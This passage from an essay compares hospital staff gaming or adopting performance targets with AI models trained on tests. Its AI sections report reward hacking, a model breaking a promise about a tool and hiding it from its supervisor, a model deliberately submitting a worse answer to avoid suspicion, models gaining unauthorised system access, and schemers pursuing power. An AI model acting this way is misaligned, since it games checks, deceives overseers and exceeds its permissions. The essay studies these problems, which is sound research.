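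Harris and Tayler say surrogation might lead a manager to relabel returns, or to let quality slip in the hope that faulty products won't come back. Both could just as easily be gaming, since a manager who relabels a return knows the customer was unhappy, and one who hopes faulty products won't come back knows they are faulty. Either way, their point still holds that devotion to the tolerance is nearly harmless but devotion to the returns count can be dangerous.

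Carol's devotion has a limit that Ben's lacks. In the earlier model she gives the metric a weight of 8, so she moves a patient early only if that reduces his care by less than 8 points. If moving an unstable man would cut his care from 10 points to 1, she scores moving him at 1 + 8 = 9 and keeping him at 10, so she keeps him. Ben thinks the move is good for the man, so the actual danger doesn't stop him. He may do more harm than Carol in the worst cases, even though evidence could change his mind more easily.

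The harm also depends on the rank of the person who believes in the metric. Harris and Tayler point out that a flawed metric does more damage when a company uses it to judge many managers at once. A nurse who believes in a bad metric affects her own patients, but a chief executive who shares her belief can impose the metric on every ward. He may also push his staff into gaming, as may have happened at Wells Fargo.

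### Audits and weaker rewards

Most of the standard advice is about people like Dan. In *EAA PhD Forum 2017 Presentation*, a talk for doctoral students in accounting, Bloomfield (2017) lists what an organisation can limit to discourage staff from managing the measure: the error in the measure, the strength of the incentive, staff's discretion over how they work and what they report, and transparency. Limiting transparency presumably helps because people find it harder to aim at a formula they can't see. Hiding the formula would also make it harder for Anna to learn from the figures.

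These limits work better together than alone. The table shows which option Dan picks in the model when the hospital changes the reward for the reported figure, the penalty for a false record, or both. His score for that option is in brackets.

| | Weak audits (penalty 2) | Strict audits (penalty 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Large reward (8) | Types in a false time (16) | Moves the patient early (14) |
| Small reward (3) | Types in a false time (11) | Keeps the patient and records the breach (10) |

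As before, strict audits alone stop Dan from lying but make the patient worse off, and a smaller reward alone leaves him lying. He treats the patient properly and reports it honestly only when the hospital both audits strictly and reduces the reward. Carol and Ben move the patient early in all four cases.

Weaker rewards might still prevent some people from becoming adopters. Harris and Tayler note that a bonus makes a metric more conspicuous as well as more lucrative, and Bentley's result also suggests that less pressure at the start would produce fewer adopters later. Neither point gives much reason to expect weaker rewards to change the minds of existing adopters.

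A company that weakens its rewards may lose some of the effort they produced. *Information, Incentives, and Attention*, by Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang, reports a field experiment in a large retail chain. Store managers received information about a profit metric, performance pay based on it, both, or neither. The information and the pay each raised profits significantly. Standard economic theory suggests that each should make the other more effective, but the researchers did not find this. They think both worked partly by directing managers' attention. If so, a company might keep some of the benefit of a bonus by showing people the metric without paying them for it. However, profit is close to what a retail chain wants, and directing attention to a metric further from the company's goal could do more harm.

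### Choosing the strategy and revising the measure

Ben needs to see that the metric and the purpose are different things, and an audit won't teach him that. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013) tested whether managers surrogate less when they help choose the strategy, and found that they do. The researchers were surprised to find no such effect from deliberating about the strategy, which is a large part of choosing one.

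Consultation alone may therefore not reduce surrogation. If a hospital asks its nurses to discuss what good care means when the board has already made the decision, they get only the discussion, which did not seem to help. Making the choice themselves may help because people feel more committed to the strategy or remember more clearly what they chose. The researchers describe taking part in the choice as both necessary and sufficient for reducing surrogation, but "necessary" seems too strong because other experiments have reduced it without letting anyone choose a strategy.

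The remedy is also hard to apply widely. Most of a hospital's 5,000 staff can't help choose its strategy the way ten executives can, and a nurse who joins next year will inherit a choice other people made. Letting staff choose the metric would be easier, but it might not have the same effect, because someone who designed the four-hour percentage could be even more attached to it than Carol is.

Employers might instead let staff revise a metric they did not choose. Kelly Wang, Mandy Cheng and Linda Chang tested this in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, an experiment about investing in new products. They varied whether managers had a flexible or an inflexible measurement system, and whether the business environment changed quickly or slowly. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment changed quickly and the investments had opportunity costs, meaning that money spent on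 one project was unavailable for another.

UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* explains flexibility with the example of a car company that wants to be innovative and counts the new features in each model. Its managers notice that customers have begun to care more about after-sales service. Under a flexible system, they can add a measure of innovation in service, while under an inflexible one they have to keep counting features. The researchers think flexibility works because it invites managers to ask whether a measure still suits the strategy, and they can't ask that without noticing that the measure and the strategy are different.

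If they are right, inviting managers to revise their measures may matter more than the revisions themselves. A manager who reviews her measures every quarter and changes nothing has still had to think about what they are for. In a stable business she may start confirming last quarter's measures without thinking, which could be why the benefit depended on change. Their explanation also fits the finding by Black and colleagues that people who took longer over their answers surrogated less. It fits less well with the 2013 result on deliberation, unless people need to think about the purpose while using the measure, and not just when discussing strategy.

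### Asking people to explain themselves

Bentley's chess experiment, reported in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting* (2019), tested a simpler remedy by letting players explain their bets to the boss. Bentley notes that this worked even though the boss could not check whether the explanations were true. When the players later bet for themselves again, those who had explained their bets also wrote more about aspects of the game that the material count leaves out.

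An IT help desk described in Strategic Finance judged its technicians by how many requests they closed in a shift, so they picked the easy ones and left difficult problems waiting for weeks. Management then had them submit short daily reports on their work. A technician who had closed only two requests could now explain that one of them needed skills nobody else had, and the technicians no longer felt they had to chase easy work.

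This remedy addresses both gaming and sincere adoption. Dan has less reason to distort his work if an honest explanation will protect him, and if he never distorts it, he doesn't need to convince himself that the metric is the goal. But Bentley's players explained themselves while the boss was judging them, so the experiment is evidence only that explanations can prevent the problem. If a hospital introduced written explanations after ten years of the four-hour target, Ben might still write only about how quickly his patients had left.

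What people have to explain also matters. *Performance evaluation criteria and information processing in complex decision making* (He, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 82 business professionals in China estimated a subsidiary's profit and decided how much of $2 million to invest in it. Half read the accounts in dollars and half in millions of dollars. The unit should make no difference, but people tend to notice that 1,630,000 is a big number and pay less attention to the unit. The researchers told some participants that experts would judge how well they justified their decision process, and told the others that experts would judge how well they explained why their decision served the company's objective. The best explanations earned a small bonus.

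Participants who had to justify their process recommended investing an average of $1.40 million when the accounts were in dollars and $1.17 million when they were in millions. Those who had to refer to the objective recommended $1.21 million and $1.28 million respectively, a gap that could easily be chance. Everybody had read the objective, so knowing it does not alone explain the difference. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the direction they predicted, and got p = 0.050 for investments and p = 0.032 for profit estimates. A two-tailed test would double both p-values, putting them above the usual 0.05 threshold.

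The experiment was about conspicuous numbers in general and did not test whether anyone mistook a measure for a strategy. A second experiment came closer to testing this. Participants saw a subsidiary whose net income came either from lasting sources or from temporary ones that added up to the same total. Those who had to refer to the objective were better at telling the two apart. Likewise, a nurse who has to write "why this move was good for the patient" may notice more than one who has to write "how I managed the patient's flow".

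### Patients on the agenda

The best field evidence on reminders of purpose comes from the two medical device companies mentioned earlier. In *Using emphasis frames to embed values*, Martyn, Sweeney and Lillis (2025) studied one company in depth and then a similar one, to see how managers handled competing targets for quality, service and cost. The companies had similar mission statements, but their managers used them very differently.

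Two of the researchers describe in FM magazine a company that opened every town hall meeting and project review with its mission of improving patients' lives. Staff watched videos of patients who had received the company's products. When discussing defects, one manager reminded people that the patient could be their mother, father or brother. Managers presented lower costs as a way to reach people who could not yet afford the products. When they had to choose between paying for overtime and delivering late, they asked which option fitted the mission, and this made them more inclined to pay.

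Managers in the other company felt little connection to its official values, which they described as generic and frequently changing. Local leaders talked instead about keeping the site open and protecting jobs in the area. This message also helped managers weigh one target against another, and the researchers regard both companies' approaches as effective. But saving the site is a different goal from helping patients, and the site's leaders reinforced their message by regularly comparing its labour costs with those of sister sites. A manager there could easily come to treat the cost comparison as the goal itself.

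The researchers observed how managers reasoned about their targets but did not measure how many had mistaken a target for its purpose, or whether patients did better under one approach than the other. The contrast between the companies still suggests that a mission statement does little unless people use it to make decisions. Even a good routine could stop working, since Merton would expect some managers eventually to care more about putting the mission first on the agenda than about the patients in the videos.

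Such videos might also influence Carol, though most of these remedies would not. She would learn nothing new from a revised metric or an explanation of how it differs from good care. Seeing a patient who was moved too early might make her care more about the patient and less about the column. This is a guess, because the experiments mostly measured judgments and choices, not what people valued for its own sake.

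### Four weeks of back pain

Harris and Tayler's main example of good practice combines several of these ideas. Intermountain Healthcare, an American health system, wants to provide high-quality care at low cost. Most lower back pain goes away on its own within a few weeks, and surgery or drugs can make it worse. Practising doctors helped Intermountain develop a strategy of avoiding unnecessary treatment. Intermountain then measured how often doctors waited at least four weeks after seeing a patient before recommending an X-ray, an MRI scan or something more invasive.

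A doctor could easily mistake this metric for the purpose and make everybody wait, including someone who urgently needs a scan. Intermountain set the target at 80% rather than 100% to remind doctors that waiting is wrong for some patients, such as those who have already been in pain for a month when they come in. It paid no bonus for meeting the target and also judged doctors on many other measures, including patient satisfaction, hospital readmissions and the total cost of care. Brett Muse, a doctor who helped introduce the strategy, found that colleagues became "glassy-eyed" when he presented data, so he started with the medical problem and brought in the figures afterwards.

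The 80% target allows for judgment but can't replace it. If a doctor sees 100 patients with back pain and 15 need a scan at once, she can scan all 15 and still reach 85%. If 30 need one, she has to miss the target or make ten of them wait. If only five do, she could order 15 unnecessary scans and still meet it. England's hospital targets of 95% and 92% also allowed for exceptions, but people still gamed them. The lack of a bonus and the doctors' part in designing the strategy may therefore have mattered more than the percentage.

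Tayler advised Intermountain, and the article supports its claim of success with the opinions of Muse and an Intermountain executive. It does not compare the doctors with others who had a bonus or a 100% target, or report how many patients got unnecessary scans before and after. Intermountain also did several things at once, so even a clear improvement would not show which of them worked.

### What the remedies cost

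Using more measures makes it harder to mistake any one of them for the purpose, and Choi and colleagues found less surrogation when pay depended on several. But each measure then counts for less. If a bank judges its staff by a dozen equally weighted measures, an employee who ignores one loses only about 8% of her score. She may also be unsure what her employer most wants. FM magazine warns that managers with conflicting targets often focus on whatever is easiest to measure or defend, so even with a long list of measures they can fixate on the same one they would have anyway.

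Discretion helps adopters think, but it also makes gaming easier to hide. A help-desk technician who has done very little all day can write that his two tickets were unusually complex, and his supervisor may not know enough to disagree. A manager who is allowed to revise her own measures can drop the ones that make her look bad. Bloomfield's advice to limit discretion therefore conflicts with Wang, Cheng and Chang's advice to extend it. An organisation could partly reconcile the two by letting staff revise a measure only before the period it covers, and by having somebody else check the results. Written explanations also take time. If 200 employees each spend ten minutes a day on them, that adds up to about 33 hours of work daily, not counting the time supervisors spend reading them.

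Dropping a target altogether can lose real gains, such as the shorter waits in English hospitals. General practice in Scotland provides some evidence of this. In 2004 the UK introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which paid general practices for meeting quality indicators. Scotland abolished the payments in 2016 but went on collecting the data for three years, while England kept paying. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* compares the two countries. Recorded quality in Scotland fell relative to England on 12 of 16 indicators after one year and on 10 of 16 after three.

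The largest falls after three years were in things that doctors record by ticking a box, such as planning mental health care and screening the feet of people with diabetes. Some doctors may have kept doing these things but stopped ticking the box. But control of blood pressure and blood sugar also got substantially worse, which is harder to explain as a change in recording. Flu vaccination and the use of drugs to prevent blood clots in heart patients did not change. The 2025 review *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* cautions that changes in care are difficult to separate from changes in recording, both when payments begin and when they end.

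If most Scottish doctors had adopted the indicators as their own goals, their figures should have held up when the payments stopped. The figures fell, which suggests that some of the work still depended on the payments after 12 years, although Scotland also redirected its efforts to improve quality at the same time. The fall does not show that the doctors were gaming, since the money may have paid for staff and time that they used to look after patients.

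Replacing a target may lower performance less than abolishing it. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, local health commissioners let practices leave the QOF without losing money if they joined a local scheme that rewarded more holistic care. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, report that 29 of the 36 practices left. Using the national QOF data, they found a small but statistically significant reduction in performance. The practices chose whether to leave, so those that left may have differed in other ways from those that stayed. The QOF data also cover only what the old scheme rewarded, so they would not show whether doctors used the extra freedom to spend more time with lonely patients.

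## Do AI systems trained on tests resemble the adopter or the gamer?

Developers who train an AI model to write software have much the same difficulty as hospital managers. They want programs that work, but that is hard to check, so they score the model on whether its programs pass a set of tests. A model that scores well might be pursuing working software, as Anna pursues good care. It might instead be pursuing passed tests, much as Carol pursues a green column, or the score itself, which would make it more like Dan. Saying that a model pursues something here means only that its behaviour changes as we would expect if it did, whether or not it feels anything.

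### How a model learns from tests

Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program scores the attempts. Suppose the developers want code that adds up an invoice and takes off a discount. Training on that problem goes roughly like this:

1. The model writes many different answers. The recipe in Oakland University's *From Base Model to Frontier Reasoner*, a university lecture, uses between 16 and 64.
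2. An automated grader runs each answer on test invoices whose correct totals it already has.
3. An answer that passes scores 1, and one that fails scores 0.
4. The training program compares each score with the rest of the group.
5. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes, so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

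The comparison in the fourth step is

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If four of 16 answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing answer about −0.58. If all 16 pass, none is better than average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

None of these steps depends on why an answer passed. One answer might add up any invoice correctly, while another checks for the test invoices and prints their expected totals. Both score 1, but the second is reward hacking, which means scoring highly without solving the task in the intended way. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that recent leading models do this, and that the models' methods have become more varied and sophisticated as the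 models have improved.

Reward hacking is a behaviour, like typing in a false departure time, and does not reveal a motive. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may have learned to skip difficult tests as a fixed habit, without reasoning about its score. Conversely, a model that cares only about its score may never cheat if it expects honest work to score best.

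### Does a model trained with reward want reward?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training a model with reward doesn't necessarily make reward its goal, because reward shapes the model and need not be something the model thinks about. A model can reliably take highly rewarded actions without having any concept of reward. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. Running right was a proxy goal, meaning that it went along with high reward in training but wasn't what the researchers intended.

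As Turner argued, training need not produce a model that pursues reward, but it still might. A capable model can work out that it is in training and that something is scoring it. In 2023 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classified models by the goals they might end up with. Some would pursue what the developers reward, and some would pursue something close to it, as the coin agent did. Others would seek a high score on the current task for its own sake. The ones that worried him most, which he called schemers, would seek a high score because it helps them gain power later. He compared a model that pursues what the developers reward to an engineer who is trying to build the right widget and is not thinking about the performance review.

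Frank, a sixth hypothetical nurse, is an example of the schemer. He wants to run the hospital one day so that he can spend its money on a friend's research unit. He meets every target because a good record will get him promoted.

Now suppose that one of the invoice tests is wrong and expects a total that ignores the discount. Simplified versions of the four models would act like this:

| What the model wants | Closest nurse | It thinks the grader only counts passed tests | It thinks the grader rewards reporting bad tests | It is sure nobody is grading |
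|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working software | Anna | Reports the bad test | Reports it | Reports it |
| Passed tests | Carol | Writes code that passes it | Writes code that passes it | Writes code that passes it |
| A high score | Dan | Writes code that passes it | Reports it | Hard to predict |
| Power later on | Frank | Writes code that passes it | Reports it | Does whatever serves its own aim |

A model could also resemble Ben by taking a passed test as proof that the program works. It would write code to satisfy the bad test until somebody showed it that a customer had paid too much.

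Dan is an imperfect match for the model that wants a high score. He wants his bonus so he can pay the rent, and human gamers nearly always want the reward for the sake of something else. In that respect Dan is more like Frank, although most things people want money for are much less alarming than a schemer's plans. A model that wants a high score for its own sake has made a number its final goal, as Erin did with the percentage on the screen, so it is a gamer with respect to the tests but an adopter with respect to the score.

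### Several motives with the same score

Training doesn't clearly favour one of these motives over another. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris explained why in December 2025, using what they call the behavioural selection model. They treat an AI system as a collection of patterns of thought, each of which gains influence when it leads to actions that training reinforces. A motive is "fit" if acting on it makes it stronger.

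Suppose 50 of 1,000 training problems have a faulty test. A model whose goal is to write working software will fail those 50 and score at most 95%. Models whose goal is to pass tests, get a high score or gain power later can all reach 100%. Training therefore discourages the goal the developers intended, but gives them no reason to expect any one of the other three over the rest.

*Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests why training might favour a model that wants a high score for its own sake over one that schemes. Wanting a high score is a simple goal that applies to every problem, so training reinforces it everywhere. Scheming is just as general but requires an extra piece of reasoning, that the score matters only because of some later aim. If the model never has to act on that reasoning during training, the reasoning might fade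 and leave a model that simply wants the score. This would be a little like Dan coming to care about the percentage after five years of watching it. Redwood's explanation is disuse, which is a conjecture. Bentley attributed a similar change in his chess players to cognitive dissonance, and his explanation is at least based on an experiment.

The article's main point is that wanting a high score is only one of several related motivations. It uses the term "fitness-seekers" for models that want to be reinforced or selected, or want something that leads very directly to it. One kind wants the highest score on the current task. Another cares only about the rewards that follow from its current action, which amounts to the same thing when the only score arrives at the end. A third, the influence-seeker, wants its own way of thinking to persist in the version of the model that people use, and will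 give up reward to achieve that. It resembles a nurse who turns down a bonus because she might lose her job by accepting it.

The difference matters when developers test a model's motives. The article describes an "honest test" in which developers truthfully offer a model control of its own training inside an isolated system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that seeks only reward on the current task should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to release it. An influence-seeker should decline. Developers who discard or retrain every model that takes the offer could therefore end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to notice. A model may also not believe the offer, just as the nurses may not believe that no one is watching them.

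### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Telling a model what its grader likes doesn't work well as a test of its motives. When Højmark and colleagues tried this, some models recognised the test. One said it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so it gave the answer a loyal model would give, but for the sake of the reward. The researchers therefore trained beliefs about the grader into the models instead.

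The researchers began with coding style choices that have no correct answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. For each choice, they described a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotes. An AI model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed AI models acting on it, so that a model that read them could not simply copy the behaviour.

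In early trials the researchers instilled only one preference at a time, which gave misleading results. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that European Union law favored a certain style, it concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. A model trained to help users could likewise assume that users share the grader's taste. Ben reasons similarly when he takes the official target as a guide to good care.

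The final design therefore gave the grader an opponent. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, while another copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = share of code with double quotes when the grader prefers them − share when users prefer them.

A model that acts to please users should have a negative gap, one that acts to please the grader should have a positive gap, and one that acts to please neither should have a gap near zero. Other comparisons set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or EU law.

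To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anybody can download: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short programming problems, the measure identified the right target every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers think their training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards the grader. This is plausible, since the version's gap had at least moved towards users, but it also means that a change in the gap is more reliable than the size of a single gap.

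### Broken promises

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The checkpoints came from a training run that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between other pairs, such as users and EU law, changed much less. The later checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to authority in general.

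A further experiment tested honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. Each then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, which it turned out to need for the task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise, over about 300 attempts in each case.

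| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had read the documents. Learning that the grader wanted the task finished changed the rate very little, perhaps because the model had already been behaving as if this were true, while learning that the grader wanted honesty changed it a great deal. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, which the researchers attributed to the model having read so much about honesty. The pattern was similar on a second task, in which a model had to falsify a regulatory report or face bad consequences.

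In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It reasons that its grader will probably run the tests, promises not to use the tool, then uses it and doesn't tell the supervisor. The researchers chose this example because it was clear, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way. But in this case the model resembles Dan, because it recalled what the people in charge wanted and still did what it thought would score well.

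A final experiment used two models that Redwood had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the test files. On one point of style, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The difference fits Redwood's earlier impression that gpt-oss-120b had absorbed the training more deeply. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

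Unlike Bentley's players, who became attached to a particular measure, the cheating models became more likely to follow whatever the grader seemed to prefer, even when it had nothing to do with passing tests.

### How far the o3 results go

The experiment can't show whether a model pursues a high score for its own sake or for some further purpose. Dan and Frank would both break the promise when the grader rewards finishing and keep it when the grader rewards honesty. They should behave differently once graders can no longer affect anything Frank cares about, because he would then have no reason to satisfy them. To test this, researchers would have to convince a model that it had reached that point, and a model like Frank would be watching for tricks.

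A version of Ben's mistake also remains possible. An employee whose boss praises honesty but pays only for finished work may conclude that the pay shows what the company really wants. A model could likewise take the grader as better evidence of its developers' wishes than anything their leaders say. The percentages alone can't rule this out, but it is less likely because the documents described the leadership's demand for honesty as strict, and the transcript above doesn't support it.

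The researchers also examined whether the method explained the trend, since later checkpoints might absorb documents better, or think for longer and so remember them more often. Neither possibility adequately explained it. A general improvement in memory should also have widened the gaps between users, leadership and EU law, but those gaps were steadier. The researchers could not exclude side effects of the extra training, and most of their tasks were short. They also studied only one training run of this kind, which did not include safety training, so the 87% does not estimate how often the o3 that people used broke its promises.

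The first outside attempt to repeat the finding, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), did not find the effect. It applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after this type of reinforcement learning. Olmo's training may not have had the same result as o3's. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model could also come from a poor set-up, and they had to revise their own documents and training many times before the method worked reliably.

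Højmark and colleagues collect hints of the same thing in newer models from developers' own reports. A tool that reads internal activity found signs that Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the company Anthropic, was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. Awareness alone doesn't show that a model wants to please the grader, just as Anna's knowledge of the weekly meeting doesn't show that she wants to please anyone. The report on Claude Fable 5 contains stronger evidence, because suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

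Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A nurse who types in three hours and fifty-two minutes instead of a round number is also trying to avoid suspicion. Unlike Ben, neither could believe that a good figure means the work went well.

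Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, which it ran with some safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, partly to poor security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". That willingness sounds more like Carol, or a nurse whose attention has narrowed to six amber rows, than like Dan. But a model that expected a grader to reward the task would have persisted just as much.

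### More kinds of test

Some researchers expect training on a wider variety of problems to produce more models like Dan. *Physics of RL* explains the idea with a simple mathematical model, in which a model reasons about its grader in some attempts and not in others:

average score = p × (score when it does) + (1 − p) × (score when it doesn't).

Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 1% of its attempts, and those attempts score 0.6 on average while the rest score 0.4. The overall average is 0.402. Training makes the attempts with this reasoning more common because they score well above that average. But the other attempts also improve as the model learns the tricks of each kind of problem. If their average reaches 0.6 while reasoning about the grader is still rare, that reasoning loses its advantage and never spreads to most attempts.

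The variety of problems affects which of these happens first. With 10,000 attempts and ten kinds of problem, the model gets 1,000 attempts to learn the tricks of each kind. With 1,000 kinds, it gets ten. A trick for adding up invoices doesn't help with writing a chess program, but asking what the grader will check may help with both, so the model can practise that in all 10,000 attempts. In this simplified example, the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more variety is needed for the model to learn it first.

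*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) generalises such arguments. Its framework measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and the researchers have tested it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. These include seeking reward but also checking one's work, so variety need not make a model worse overall.

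If the prediction is right, varying the tests has a drawback that the research on staff did not suggest. In the experiment by Wang, Cheng and Chang, managers who could revise their measures surrogated less. A model trained on a thousand different tests also has little chance to become attached to any one of them, but its training strongly favors getting good at working out what the next grader will reward. The managers had to think about the strategy to choose their revisions, whereas the model only takes the tests that its developers give it.

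### Proxy failure

The resemblance between hospitals and AI training may have a common cause. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) propose a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, for Goodhart's law, Merton's goal displacement, failures in machine learning and some animal courtship. When a regulator rewards or selects agents by an imperfect proxy for its goal, this creates pressure for the proxy and the goal to diverge, and they do diverge unless something else prevents it.

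In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid residents a cent for every rat's tail, to reduce the number of rats. Residents seem to have cut off tails and let the rats go, and some bred rats for their tails. In an interview published by the University of Bonn (2023), however, one of the researchers stresses that the pressure on a measure doesn't necessarily make it useless, and that much of their work concerns what keeps that pressure in check.

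John and colleagues argue that proxy failure needs no intention or awareness, so the concept can cover both a machine and a government department but can't answer the question about motives. The rat breeders of Hanoi were surely after the money, while the coin agent was not aware that it was pursuing the wrong goal. Both are cases of proxy failure, which could also occur in a hospital whether its nurses were like Ben, Carol or Dan.

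The theory suggests, though, that a model in training may have more in common with a whole hospital than with one nurse, because it contains many patterns of behaviour that gain or lose influence. The agents that a hospital's regulator rewards are people, while those in John and colleagues' table of AI examples are possible strategies or outcomes. Training could turn a model into a gamer by strengthening a pattern that appeared in 1% of attempts, much as promotion can fill the top of a police force with gamers.

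In a commentary on the article, *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, Ainslie (2024) writes that a proxy can become "a goal in its own right" if it makes a good story, which the common mechanism leaves out. His example is the belief that avoiding a certain food is morally good. People can get satisfaction from such a belief entirely in their imagination, so it can survive without predicting anything or bringing any outside reward. Ainslie thinks this sets the human mind apart from the article's other cases. It fits Carol well, because she enjoys a green column whether or not anyone pays her for it. In the training described above, the score comes from a grader outside the model, and the model can't strengthen a habit without that outside score.

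### Where staff and models differ

A bonus affects Dan only if he knows about it, and he can decide that it isn't worth the extra work. A model in training receives nothing that it could spend or turn down. The grader scores each attempt after it is over, and the score's only effect is to change the model's weights, even if the model doesn't know that a grader exists. The closest human equivalent may be the slow formation of habit, as with Merton's clerk.

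Staff also bring values with them. Anna cared about patients before she ever saw the screen. A model likewise starts reinforcement learning with dispositions, which it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and usually from examples of good answers. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines how these dispositions affect what the model learns next. One idea it illustrates is that early advantages compound, so a small difference between two tendencies could become a large one. Models and nurses differ here in degree, but probably by a lot, since no hospital can go over the same nurse's reactions thousands of times and adjust them directly.

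A nurse who hates the target can resign, complain to her union or secretly tape her supervisors, as the police officer Adrian Schoolcraft did in New York. If enough nurses like her leave, the remaining staff will be more comfortable with the target on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. A model can't resign from its training. If one of its tendencies lowers the score, the updates weaken that tendency in the same model.

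The hospital managers in Wisconsin also acted out of fear of public shame, a motive with no clear counterpart in a model. The o3 results can be explained without shame or pride, even though models were trained on a great deal of writing about both and can write about them convincingly. Much of what is known about why staff chase numbers may therefore be of little use for understanding models.

Motives can depend on the setting for both people and AI systems. Højmark and colleagues describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. The same model might think about graders when it writes code, because coding problems resemble its training, but rely on simple habits of pleasing people when it chats. Merton likewise meant his categories to apply to particular roles. The o3 figures come from coding and office tasks, so they are weak evidence about how such a model would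 answer a health question.

Researchers can run experiments on models that managers could not run on employees. They can give two identical copies of a model opposite beliefs, which is why the evidence on o3 separates motives more cleanly than anything from Wells Fargo or the police. They may also be able to remove what a model learned by cheating. Punishing the cheating that a monitor detects can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu and colleagues instead direct the updates from detected cheating into a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this prevented cheating, including kinds the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. They tested only small models and simple monitors, and they measured cheating but not motives.
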